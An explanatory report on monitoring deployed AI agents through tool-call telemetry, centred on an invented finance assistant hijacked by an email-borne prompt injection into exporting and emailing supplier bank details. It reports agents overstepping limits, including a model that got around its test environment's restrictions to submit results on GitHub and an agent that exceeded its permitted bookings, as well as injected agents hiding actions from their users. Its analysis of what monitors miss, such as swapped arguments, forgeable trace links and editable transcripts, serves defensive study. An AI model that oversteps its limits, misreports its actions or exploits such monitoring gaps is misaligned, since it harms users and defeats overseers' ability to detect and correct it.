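# Monitoring deployed AI agents: tool-call records, changes of plan and chains of delegation

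## What is a compromised agent, and why watch its actions?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool (a function or an outside service) to carry it out, reads the result and repeats this until the task is done. Agents write software, sort email and make payments, and often pass part of a job to other agents. Monitoring an agent means recording these steps and judging whether they fit the task its user set.

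The need to monitor agents' actions has grown as agents have moved from reading to acting. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that the share of "action" tools, those that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A system that only answers questions can mislead its user, but one that can use an email account and a payment tool can do damage before anybody reads its answer. Srikumar and Nguyen also report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Governments have noticed these risks too, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, devotes separate chapters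 to the risks of agents' privileges, their behaviour and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for them.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. If it produces a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model writes a message without calling a tool. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

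*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents against injected instructions, describes the same loop in notation. At step *t*, the model reads the context *H*ₜ, which holds the user's task and everything that has happened since. It then outputs an action *A*ₜ, consisting of optional text *R*ₜ and a set of tool calls *C*ₜ. The run ends when *C*ₜ is empty.

An agent can act without first stating a plan. Codex has a tool called update_plan, which the model can use to write down its intended steps, but calling it is optional, and so is the explanatory text *R*ₜ. If the agent doesn't state its plan, anyone who wants to notice a change in it has to infer it from the agent's actions.

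Agents can also create subtasks or further agents to complete complex work, as ASD (2026) notes. To the agent that hands over the work, this can look like any other call, with a request sent and a result returned, but the call may be running a second loop with its own prompt and tools.

The loop is vulnerable when the harness appends a tool result, which may contain a stranger's words, to the same running text as the user's instruction. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) call this context mixing and consider it the root cause, because current models do not reliably separate instructions they should trust from data they should only read.

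### An invented example: the finance assistant

In this invented example, a company asks its finance assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails and pay invoice 1042. The table lists the tool calls from a run that goes wrong.

| Call | Agent | Tool call | Tool result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Finance assistant | List this week's supplier emails | Two emails |
| 2 | Finance assistant | Read the first email | A supplier's note about invoice 1042 |
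| 3 | Finance assistant | Read the second email | A delivery notice, then text telling the reader to send the supplier list to an outside address |
| 4 | Finance assistant | Read invoice 1042 | €4,650 due, "revised amount, see purchase order 311" |
| 5 | Finance assistant | Look up purchase order 311 | Old amount €4,200, new amount €4,650 |
| 6 | Finance assistant | Export the supplier list | A file of names and bank details |
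| 7 | Finance assistant | Email the file to the outside address | Success |
| 8 | Finance assistant | Hand payment of invoice 1042 to the payments agent | Success, once call 9 has finished |
| 9 | Payments agent | Pay €4,650 to the supplier | Success |

The assistant departs from the obvious course twice. In call 5, it looks up a purchase order that the instruction never mentioned, only because the invoice referred to it. A careful clerk would have done the same. The assistant also makes calls 6 and 7 because of something it read, but that text, in the result of call 3, came from somebody with no right to give it orders. In a clean run, the assistant ignores the text and doesn't make calls 6 and 7, and the remaining calls keep their numbers. The assistant can end both runs with the same message, which summarizes two emails and reports that invoice 1042 is paid.

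### Four causes of abnormal behaviour

The finance assistant in the table is compromised, although it broke no access rule. It has permission to read the supplier list and to send email. It fits the definition of a hijacked agent in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents in high-performance computing: something the agent reads while working leads it to do things its task does not call for, although the account and the agent's settings allow every step. "Compromised" is a broader term that also covers an agent whose tools or credentials an attacker controls.

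The attack in call 3 is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a tool result that the agent follows as if its user had given them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the failure as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page may decide what the page contains, but that doesn't give them authority over what a visiting agent does. Gong and Deng distinguish a call to a tool that the task never required, such as call 7, from a call to the right tool with altered arguments. If the email had swapped the bank account in call 9, the sequence of tools would have looked as expected.

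Real injections can be polished. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring, but it directs the recipient's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In tests against ChatGPT, it worked 50% of the time with one user request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text do not usually catch such messages, because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

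An attacker who has tampered with a tool or stolen a credential does not need to persuade the model of anything. If the tool behind call 4 returned a doctored invoice, the assistant could make no mistakes and still pay the wrong person. *MCP-DPT* (2026), an analysis of attacks on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, notes that a malicious tool server can exploit flaws in the user's software to steal data even when the model behaves correctly. An attacker with a stolen credential may not need the agent at all, because whoever holds the payments agent's key can make call 9 without calls 1 to 8.

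Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes a real theft of this sort, though the credential belonged to a company's customer. The attacker, an autonomous agent, found an access token in a code repository's deleted history. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take administrative control of the customer's workspace.

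One recent case falls between injection and tampering. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer made ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool and got back text addressed to his agent. The text requested his login name and public IP address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The company confirmed that it had sent such prompts, called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. A check that the tool was genuine would have passed, even though its results contained instructions unrelated to the user's query.

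Agents also exceed their tasks with no attacker present. The finance assistant might notice that invoice 1043 is overdue and pay that too. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an assistant working on an Australian gym's booking system reserved classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not approved and the agent could not undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case, from the company's internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model's user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, and the model got around its test environment's restrictions to submit them there. Nobody had planted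 those instructions to mislead the model, but it followed a third party's text over its user's, much as an injected agent does.

The remaining cause is ordinary error, where the agent attempts the right task but gets it wrong, often because a tool returned a misleading result. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four queries to one commercial search service, filtering by job seniority and company size. With both filters written correctly, the service returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned zero. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of the required comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the size filter out. All four replies had a success code and no error field. If call 5 failed in a similar way and returned the old version of the purchase order, the assistant might pay €4,200 and report the job complete.

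A single action seldom reveals which of these causes produced it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that deletes a production database after somebody asked it to free up storage. The agent misused a legitimate capability if it was still trying to free up storage, but its task had drifted if its goal had become destroying data. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor needs to know what came before it.

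### Why everything can look normal

Operators of ordinary software watch how long requests take and how many return errors. *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains that common monitoring tools count a request as successful if it returns HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, within an acceptable time. All nine of the finance assistant's calls could pass that test, including call 7, which promptly sends the email to the address the agent supplied. Access logs don't help either, because the account has permission for everything the agent did with it. Similarly, someone using a stolen key that is still valid leaves the same record as its owner would.

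The closing message is a poor guide for a different reason. As Bolin explains, it marks the end of the loop, but the real output may be the changes that tool calls made along the way. An injection can also shape the message. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 simulated scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, which resembles the finance assistant's task, the user asks about urgent emails, and the injected text makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

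Of roughly 272,000 attempts against models from 2025, 8,648 succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often attacks occur in real use. A low rate per attempt is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can send many emails needs just one to work.

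When an agent oversteps unprompted, the user may get exactly what they asked for, as the gym customer did. OpenAI draws a related lesson from its internal model, which is that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

Errors can come out as fluent prose. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that he runs. In one, a web error page ended up in a store of saved data, and the model turned it into a confident industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. None of the system's 4,286 automated tests raised an alarm. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, some of which had gone unnoticed for weeks. The study shows that a large test suite can miss this kind of failure completely, but Wu included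 only incidents in which every automated indicator had shown no problem for a time, so the figures don't measure how often such checks fail in general.

### Monitoring, prevention and the counting of alarms

Monitoring means recording an agent's actions and judging whether those actions fit the task, either during the run or afterwards. Prevention means stopping an action from taking effect, for example by withholding a permission or blocking a call.

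Prevention matters because even a perfect record of call 7 does not bring the supplier list back. But OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and Srikumar and Nguyen add that constraints only help against failures somebody has predicted. In practice, prevention and monitoring overlap. After the GitHub episode, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole trajectory (the ordered sequence of its messages, calls and results) and can pause the session while the user takes a look. ASD (2026) likewise lists ways to halt an agent alongside logs and live alerts.

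A monitor that judges runs will sometimes be wrong, and three measures describe its errors. To extend the invented example, suppose a monitor examines 200 runs of the finance assistant, of which 10 are bad and 190 are harmless. It flags 8 of the bad runs and 19 of the harmless ones, perhaps because they contain an unplanned step like call 5.

- Recall is the share of truly bad runs that the monitor flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
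- The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags: 19 out of 190, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly bad: 8 out of 27, or about 30%.

So seven in ten alarms are false, even though the monitor catches most of the bad runs and flags only one in ten harmless ones. Precision depends on how common bad runs are. If 100 of the 200 runs had been bad, the same recall and false positive rate would have produced 80 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 89%.

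## What do the records of tool calls contain, and what do they miss?

A monitor can only judge what has been recorded. It works from telemetry, the records that software emits automatically while it runs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a shared format for telemetry, and its conventions for generative AI give standard names to an agent's actions. If two companies follow these conventions, one company's monitoring product can read the records of the other's agent. Greptime (2026) dates the working group behind the conventions to April 2024. The group began with single calls to a language model and has since added agent coordination and the tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

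### The finance assistant's run as a tree of spans

A span is the record of one operation. It has a name, a start and end time, a set of attributes, an identifier of its own and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace, and the parent links arrange them as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called invoke_agent for running an agent. For running a tool, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one called execute_tool. With invented names for the tools, the finance assistant's compromised run would produce this tree:

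```
invoke_agent finance_assistant
├─ execute_tool list_emails             (call 1)
├─ execute_tool read_email              (call 2)
├─ execute_tool read_email              (call 3)
├─ execute_tool read_invoice            (call 4)
├─ execute_tool read_purchase_order     (call 5)
├─ execute_tool export_supplier_list    (call 6)
├─ execute_tool send_email              (call 7)
└─ execute_tool hand_over_payment       (call 8)
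   └─ invoke_agent payments_agent
      └─ execute_tool pay_supplier      (call 9)
```

A full trace would also have a span called chat for every query to the model.

The tree shows that the payments agent paid the supplier because the finance assistant gave it the job. It is less useful for explaining call 6, because all eight of the assistant's own calls have the same parent. The tree would look the same if the user had asked for the supplier list. Some programs put each tool call under the chat span that requested it, but that span's input includes everything the agent has read so far, so the link doesn't single out the second email as the reason for the call.

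The set of spans is still growing. By the end of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had split invoke_agent into one version for agents inside the same program and another for agents that run as a remote service. It has since added an operation called plan, which gives an agent's planning step its own span, but only if the agent's software emits one. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists plan with the other operations and says that none of these spans expose a model's private reasoning.

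### Required and optional fields

OpenTelemetry gives each field a requirement level. "Conditionally required" means software must fill in the field if a stated condition holds, and "opt-in" means software leaves the field empty unless someone turns it on. The table applies the April 2026 levels to call 3, in which the assistant reads the email with the hidden instruction, and to the invoke_agent span above it.

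| Span | Field | Requirement level | Value in this run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| execute_tool | Operation name | Required | execute_tool |
| execute_tool | Error type | Conditionally required, if the call ended in an error | None |
| execute_tool | Tool name | Recommended | read_email |
| execute_tool | Call identifier | Recommended, if available | A code for call 3 |
| execute_tool | Arguments | Opt-in | Which email to read |
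| execute_tool | Result | Opt-in | The delivery notice and the injected text |
| invoke_agent | Operation name, model provider | Required | invoke_agent, the provider's name |
| invoke_agent | Agent identifier | Conditionally required, if applicable | A code for the assistant |
| invoke_agent | Agent name, conversation identifier | Conditionally required, when available | finance_assistant, a code for the session |
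| invoke_agent | Amount of text read and written | Recommended | Two token counts |
| invoke_agent | Messages, standing instructions, list of tools | Opt-in | The user's request and everything after it |

With the default settings, the record of call 3 shows that the assistant read an email, but not what the email said. The record of the whole run is still useful, because it has nine execute_tool spans where a clean run has seven, and the two extra spans show that the assistant exported the supplier list and sent an email. The outside address is missing because it was an argument to the tool call, and the default settings don't record arguments.

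An attack that changes only a call's arguments, such as swapping the bank account in call 9, leaves even less evidence, because the default record omits arguments. The error field also doesn't reveal failures that raise no error, such as the misspelled search filter in Ye and Dang's tests. If the opt-in fields were off during an incident, investigators can recover the missing content only if another system kept it.

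The execute_tool span also has no field for the agent or the conversation. To learn which agent made call 9, a monitor has to follow the parent link up to the nearest invoke_agent span, which works only if the link is intact.

### An unfinished standard

In April 2026, both OpenTelemetry documents carried the label "Development", which the project gives to conventions that may still change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that in June, version 1.42.0 of the project's general conventions moved everything on generative AI to a separate repository. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now holds only a notice of the move.

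Secondary accounts disagree about whether OpenTelemetry's GenAI semantic conventions are stable. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrote on 22 June that the working group had stabilized them that month. Wang, writing in October for TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, reports that the conventions' new repository still labels them "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Wang's account is more convincing because it describes the repository itself. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October also mention the move to a new repository but no stabilization, so Shah may have mistaken the move for stabilization.

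The label matters to anyone searching the records because names change between versions. OpenTelemetry asks the makers of instrumentation built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names unless a user chooses the new ones. Two agents in the same company can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will, without any warning, miss records that use the other.

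A document that recommends the conventions can still depart from them. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), recommends that developers follow OpenTelemetry. But its sample traces label the model's provider gen_ai.system, where the April text uses gen_ai.provider.name, and they name the agent's tool span gen_ai.tool.call. Once somebody notices such a mismatch, software can translate between the names, as the proposal recommends for older formats.

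### How a trace passes from one program to another

The tree above assumes that the payments agent's software knows which trace it belongs to. If the payments agent runs as a separate program, the finance assistant's software has to pass that information along with the request. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, provides a short text field for this called traceparent. In one of Kube Agentic Networking's examples, an agent's request to delete a customer's data carries this value:

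`00-f5a9d214e6b8c7a9d1e2f3a4b5c6d7e8-4e5f6a7b-01`

The value has four parts, separated by hyphens:

- the version of the format
- the trace identifier
- the identifier of the span that made the request
- a set of flags, which here mean that the caller is recording the trace

The receiving program copies the trace identifier into its own span and records the caller's span as its parent. Neither program needs access to the other's records, because whoever collects both sets of records can join them later.

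A companion standard, W3C Baggage, carries named values alongside the trace. Kube Agentic Networking uses it for user.id (the user who delegated authority) and agent.id (the agent doing the work), because other components need both to decide on permissions and rate limits. The caller supplies these values as text, so a user.id doesn't prove that the user authorized anything.

On the web, these fields travel in a request's headers. An accepted proposal to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents a place for them inside MCP messages, in a field for extra data called _meta. Names in _meta normally need a prefix based on an internet domain, but traceparent and baggage are exceptions. Otherwise, one developer might write "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" while another's software looked for plain "traceparent", and the trace would not carry over from one system to the other.

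When a component drops the traceparent field, nothing visibly fails. The payments agent still pays the invoice, but its software starts a new trace. The finance assistant's trace ends with a successful hand-over, and the payments agent's trace doesn't show who requested the payment. An investigator could try to match the two traces by time, but if the payments agent handled several invoices in that minute, the investigator would also need the amounts, which are in the opt-in arguments.

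The orphaned trace also resembles one left by a thief using the payments agent's stolen key, because neither trace shows a request from the finance assistant. A shared conversation identifier can link the separate traces. The monitoring company Honeycomb groups an agent's traces this way. Its product requires the identifier on every span in a conversation, while OpenTelemetry requires it only under certain conditions.

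Links can also be false. Because traceparent is plain text, a caller that has another run's trace identifier can copy it and attach its own request to that run's tree. The links are good evidence when every component is trustworthy and correctly set up, but they weren't designed to withstand attacks.

### Four places to record

A company can record an agent's actions in its transcript, inside its program, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the underlying operating system and network. The choice of location affects what the record shows and who could falsify it.

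| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own transcript | The user's request, the model's messages, and each call and result as the model received it | Anything a tool did but left out of its result | Anyone who can edit the file, including an agent with a tool that can write to it |
| Instrumentation inside the agent's program | Operations that developers have covered, with times and parent links | Tools they haven't covered, and programs that a tool starts | Whoever controls the program, including an agent that can change its code or settings |
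| A gateway | Calls that pass through it, and its decisions to allow or block them | Calls that bypass it, and usually the user's request | Its administrator, while a caller can supply false identifiers |
| The operating system or network | Processes, file access and connections, whether or not the program reports them | The purpose of an action, and often the content of encrypted traffic | The administrator of the machine or network, or an attacker with the same access |

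The transcript is the most informative of these records because it holds the text of call 3 next to the calls that followed. It also includes the model's explanations of what it was doing, which an investigator has to check against the calls. The transcript is often the easiest record to tamper with. If the harness keeps the file in a folder the agent can write to, an agent with a general tool for running commands can alter its own history.

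Instrumentation is harder for the model to falsify, because ordinary code writes the spans. An injected email can make the model write a false explanation, but that alone doesn't remove the span for call 7. But engineers have to write that code for each agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that they must find places where it can attach, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. This takes so long that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Companies also write their own tools, and the April conventions encourage them to add the recording code by hand where automatic instrumentation doesn't reach.

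A gateway keeps its record outside the agent's program, so a compromised program can't quietly rewrite it. The gateway's record can disagree with the agent's, as it does in the deletion example from Kube Agentic Networking. The agent's span for the tool call lasts 12 milliseconds and has the status OK, while the gateway's span for the same request lasts 17 milliseconds and has the status ERROR. The gateway had refused permission. Perhaps the agent's span covers only sending the request. An investigator with only the agent's record could conclude that the agent had deleted the customer's data.

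Under the proposal, the gateway also records the reason for a refusal in a separate span that names the deciding rule. In this example the rule is "default-deny", which means the gateway blocked the action because no rule allowed it. A monitor could use such spans to find an agent that keeps attempting actions outside its permissions. But a gateway has no record of calls that never reach it, such as a command a coding agent runs on its own machine.

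Recording activity in the operating system closes part of this gap. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool for this on 30 October. The tool uses eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the core of Linux, and some instrumentation for particular programming languages. It records requests, errors, delays and connections between services in running applications, without changes to their source code. Such records can show a connection that the agent's own program never reported, but they seldom show the reason for it, since an unexpected connection could be an attack or a routine software update.

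In the finance assistant's run, call 7 would leave traces at all four points. The transcript would have the outside address and the text that suggested it. The instrumentation would have a successful send_email span, with the address if the company had opted in to recording it. A gateway would have the request if the email tool sits behind it. The network record would probably contain only an encrypted connection to the company's usual mail service, which would look the same for any other email. A thief who used the payments agent's key from another computer would leave nothing in the transcript or the instrumentation, so the company would depend on a gateway or the payment service's logs.

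### Agent records in Microsoft Defender

Commercial products combine several of these recording points. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a configuration guide from the security firm Compass Security, describes how Microsoft's Defender does this. Defender covers agents that a company builds with Microsoft's own tools, agents from elsewhere that use Microsoft's Agent 365 development kit, and coding and desktop agents on employees' computers. Each agent the company manages this way gets an identity in the company's directory, with named owners, a sign-in log and a risk score. Security staff can use that identity to connect records from different Microsoft products.

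Defender records agents on employees' computers in two ways. The first is through hooks, points where the agent's maker lets other software receive the agent's data. Claude Code, Codex CLI and two GitHub Copilot programs offer them. For agents without hooks, a separate setting makes Defender inspect their network requests. Hooks give access to content, but like instrumentation, they depend on the agent's own software to supply it. Scalzi advises companies to try these features on a few devices first, because they are available only in a test version of Defender.

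Defender can inspect each tool call before it runs if the agent was built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents. If the finance assistant were built there, Defender could examine the export in call 6 and the email in call 7, and block them if they looked suspicious. This check works like a gateway, but the default rule for real-time protection is in audit mode, and Scalzi recommends adding one that blocks.

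The records a company can search afterwards therefore depend on the licences and settings it chose earlier. The features may need an extra licence. An administrator has to connect the data sources and turn on some categories of log separately. Another setting lets Defender collect snippets of what users and agents wrote to each other as evidence. Defender's agent monitoring does not cover Microsoft's own assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft audits their activity in a different product, Purview, and a company that wants to search everything together has to import those records.

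### The privacy of captured content

The content that would best explain a compromised run is often the most sensitive. If the company records the full result of call 6, it puts a second copy of its suppliers' names and bank details in its telemetry store. The engineers who use that store to investigate slow software may have no right to see these details, and the suppliers never agreed to deal with an agent. OpenTelemetry attaches warnings about sensitive data to the fields for messages, arguments and results. It cites legal requirements, storage costs and the need for separate access rules as reasons to leave message content out by default.

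A company that needs the content has two other options under the conventions. It can put the content directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or when the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules. For systems in real use, where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and recording only a reference on the span. Many employees could then see that call 3 read an email, but only an investigator could open the email.

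The April text still listed a common format for these references as future work, so another company's monitoring product might not be able to follow them. It also describes a hook that uploads the content and can alter it first, for example to remove account numbers. The hook should run even for traces that the system discards to save space, so the content of a run can survive without its spans.

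Wang advises companies to set rules before they turn on content capture, covering who may read the content, how long to keep it, what to filter and where the data may go.

Records can keep some of the evidence without the full text. In another example from Kube Agentic Networking, a gateway blocks an email containing a social security number and credit card details. Its spans list the types of data it found and where they were in the request, but not the numbers. The proposal also suggests referring to prompts by a hash, a short string computed from the text. Matching hashes show that an agent sent the same prompt twice, but nobody can read the prompt from them.

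Filtering can also remove evidence that an investigator needs. An email address is personal data, so a filter might remove the recipient in call 7, which is the clearest sign that the supplier list left the company. Replacing the address with a hash would let the company check it against the hashed addresses of its known suppliers and find no match. But people can guess email addresses and hash their guesses, so this only partly protects the recipient's privacy. The conventions also allow long results to be shortened, but a shortened copy of the result in call 3 might keep the ordinary delivery notice and lose the injected instruction that follows it.

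## Which patterns in tool calls suggest that an agent is compromised?

A monitor can detect some signs of a compromised agent from tool names alone. Others require the arguments of the agent's calls, labels for the data it handles or its closing message. The table sorts six signs by what a monitor needs to check them, starting with those that work with OpenTelemetry's default fields. It pairs each sign from the finance assistant's compromised run with a harmless event that would look the same.

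| Signal | What the monitor needs | Sign in the compromised run | Harmless event with the same sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First use of a tool or type of resource | Tool names and a history of earlier runs | Call 6 exports the supplier list for the first time | Call 5 looks up a purchase order for the first time |
| Unusual order of calls | Tool names and times | An export and an email come between the purchase order and the payment | The assistant rereads a supplier's email before paying, because the amount has changed |
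| Volume and retries | Call counts and errors | Nine tool calls, where a clean run has seven | Four supplier emails arrive instead of two, which also makes nine calls |
| Unusual arguments or destinations | Arguments, which are opt-in | Call 7 sends an email to an address the company has never used | A supplier has moved to a new email address |
| Sensitive data read and then sent out | Sensitivity labels, and a way to recognise outside recipients | Call 6 exports bank details and call 7 sends them out | The user asks the assistant to send the supplier list to the company's auditor |
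| Mismatch between report and record | The agent's closing message and a record of its calls | The message omits the export and the email | The message also omits the purchase order lookup |

An agent's first use of a tool means little until the monitor has a baseline, a description of expected behaviour to compare a new run with. A newly installed agent has no history from which to build one, and adding a tool makes part of an existing baseline out of date. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) counts how often an agent calls each tool that appeared in the detector's training data, so a run that uses only new tools produces a row of zeros, whether it is an attack or ordinary work.

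The order of calls matters most when one step is a safeguard for another. If the finance assistant paid the invoice before looking up the purchase order, the check would come too late to prevent a wrong payment. But Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent can take different steps for the same request, backtrack after a failure and split up the work in ways its user never specified. A monitor that allowed only one exact order would flag many of these variations.

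Mishra and Sharad suggest monitoring retries with a query that counts failed or denied attempts to use login and identity services during one task. It raises an alarm if the failures reach a set number and a later attempt succeeds. The agent might be abusing a credential, or somebody might have renewed an expired password during the task. The finance assistant's run would not raise this alarm, because all nine calls succeeded.

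The arguments in tool calls can reveal attacks that don't change which tools the agent calls or in what order. If an email had led the agent to change the bank account in call 9, the clearest sign would be an account number the company had never paid before. Suppliers do change banks, so somebody would still have to ask the supplier whether the new account was theirs.

Exporting a supplier list and sending an email may each be routine for a finance assistant, but sending the exported list to a stranger is dangerous, and a monitor that checks one call at a time can't detect it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a payment can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from. One of Mishra and Sharad's queries flags any task in which an agent reads highly sensitive data and then makes a transfer to an outside recipient. Because the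 query relies on labels, it doesn't check whether the agent sent the data it had read. It would also raise an alarm if an assistant opened the supplier list and later emailed an unrelated invoice to a supplier.

A mismatch between an agent's report and its tool-call record is a useful sign of compromise because attackers often want the agent to hide what it did, as in most of the scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Agents also leave out harmless steps, so a monitor would do better to look for unreported payments, deletions and messages than for every missing lookup. If the agent wrote a plan beforehand, the monitor can also compare the calls with it.

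Requiring several signs before raising an alert can reduce false alarms. Calls 6 and 7 together show all six signs in the table, whereas call 5 shows only an unfamiliar tool and an omission from the closing message. But a monitor that required several signs would probably miss the swapped bank account, which might show only one.

### Footprint expansion without a new grant of authority

Mishra and Sharad turn the first-use signal into a rule that doesn't require access to the content of prompts or tool results. A gateway describes each call with a tuple of four labels: the class of tool, the action (such as read, search or share), the class of resource and its sensitivity. The rule applies to a delegation *d*, a grant of authority from a user to an agent. Env(*d*) is the set of distinct tuples from all calls under that grant, including calls by other agents that received part of the work.

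Under the rule, the agent's footprint has expanded suspiciously if Env(*d*) grows in a way the company monitors and nobody has recorded a new grant of authority. Mishra and Sharad call this "execution drift". A company might monitor for new classes of resource, a first write or share, and higher sensitivity.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the company's sales in the fourth quarter (Q4). The table shows the example's four steps, with invented labels to show how the tuples work.

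| Step | Tuple | Mishra and Sharad's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the sales spreadsheet | (documents, read, sales data, internal) | In scope |
| Search the customer database for customer segments | (customer database, search, customer records, internal) | Plausible |
| Read the employee compensation table | (documents, read, pay data, restricted) | Scope expansion |
| Share a detailed breakdown in a broad Slack channel | (messaging, share, message, confidential) | Dissemination |

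Every step adds a tuple, even the customer search, which is reasonable for a sales summary. Mishra and Sharad therefore sketch a narrower detector. It builds a baseline, Env₀, from the early part of the run and raises an alarm if Env(*d*) contains a high-impact tuple that is not in Env₀ and no approval followed the change.

If the early part of the run ends after the customer search, reading the pay data and posting to Slack both count as new. If it ends one step later, reading the pay data is part of the baseline and counts as expected. The company also has to decide which actions count as high-impact. Mishra and Sharad's examples are sharing data externally and writing to a sensitive resource. Reading pay data is neither, and posting to a broad Slack channel may not share data externally, so the company would have to classify both actions as high-impact for the detector to catch them.

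The finance assistant's calls 6 and 7 would add an export of restricted supplier data and a message to an outside recipient. If the user had approved the export partway through, the gateway would have recorded the new grant, and the detector would not raise an alarm. The swapped bank account would add nothing to Env(*d*), because paying the wrong account has the same four labels as paying the right one.

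The footprint can grow because of an attack, a vague instruction or an agent's own initiative, and the rule does not distinguish between these causes. Mishra and Sharad intend the rule to select runs for a person to review. Their experiments measured how much work it takes to write such a query, not how often its alarms are correct.

### TraceAegis: learning from normal runs

Under the footprint rule, somebody has to choose the labels and the high-impact actions. Some researchers have instead built detectors that learn from past runs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 47 focused on attacks and only 12 on defences. Tools for monitoring agents while they run were still at an early stage. Researchers had mostly tested them under controlled conditions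 and rarely against attackers who adapt to the detector.

TraceAegis (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is a detector that needs only the tool calls and results recorded at a gateway. In the paper's example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. It first fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, then looks up which departments match the patient's symptoms, then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order.

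TraceAegis builds its baseline from normal runs in three steps:

1. It gives every tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any run. It then lowers levels until no run goes back from a later level to an earlier one. The orthopaedics and psychiatry tools end up on the same level, so their order doesn't matter.
2. It splits each run into smaller units that follow the levels. The run above becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
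3. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges rules that belong together. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the merged rule accepts both symptoms.

TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way and flags it as a structural anomaly if any unit is missing from the baseline. Otherwise, a language model compares the details of each unit with the rules. This second check could catch a run that follows a familiar sequence but sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

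The finance assistant's export and email would fail the structural check if no normal run had combined them. A swapped bank account would pass, since the tools and their order are unchanged. The rules might also miss the swap, because when the language model compares a group of conditions, it needs only one item with a similar meaning to find a match. That works well for symptoms but may be too lenient for account numbers.

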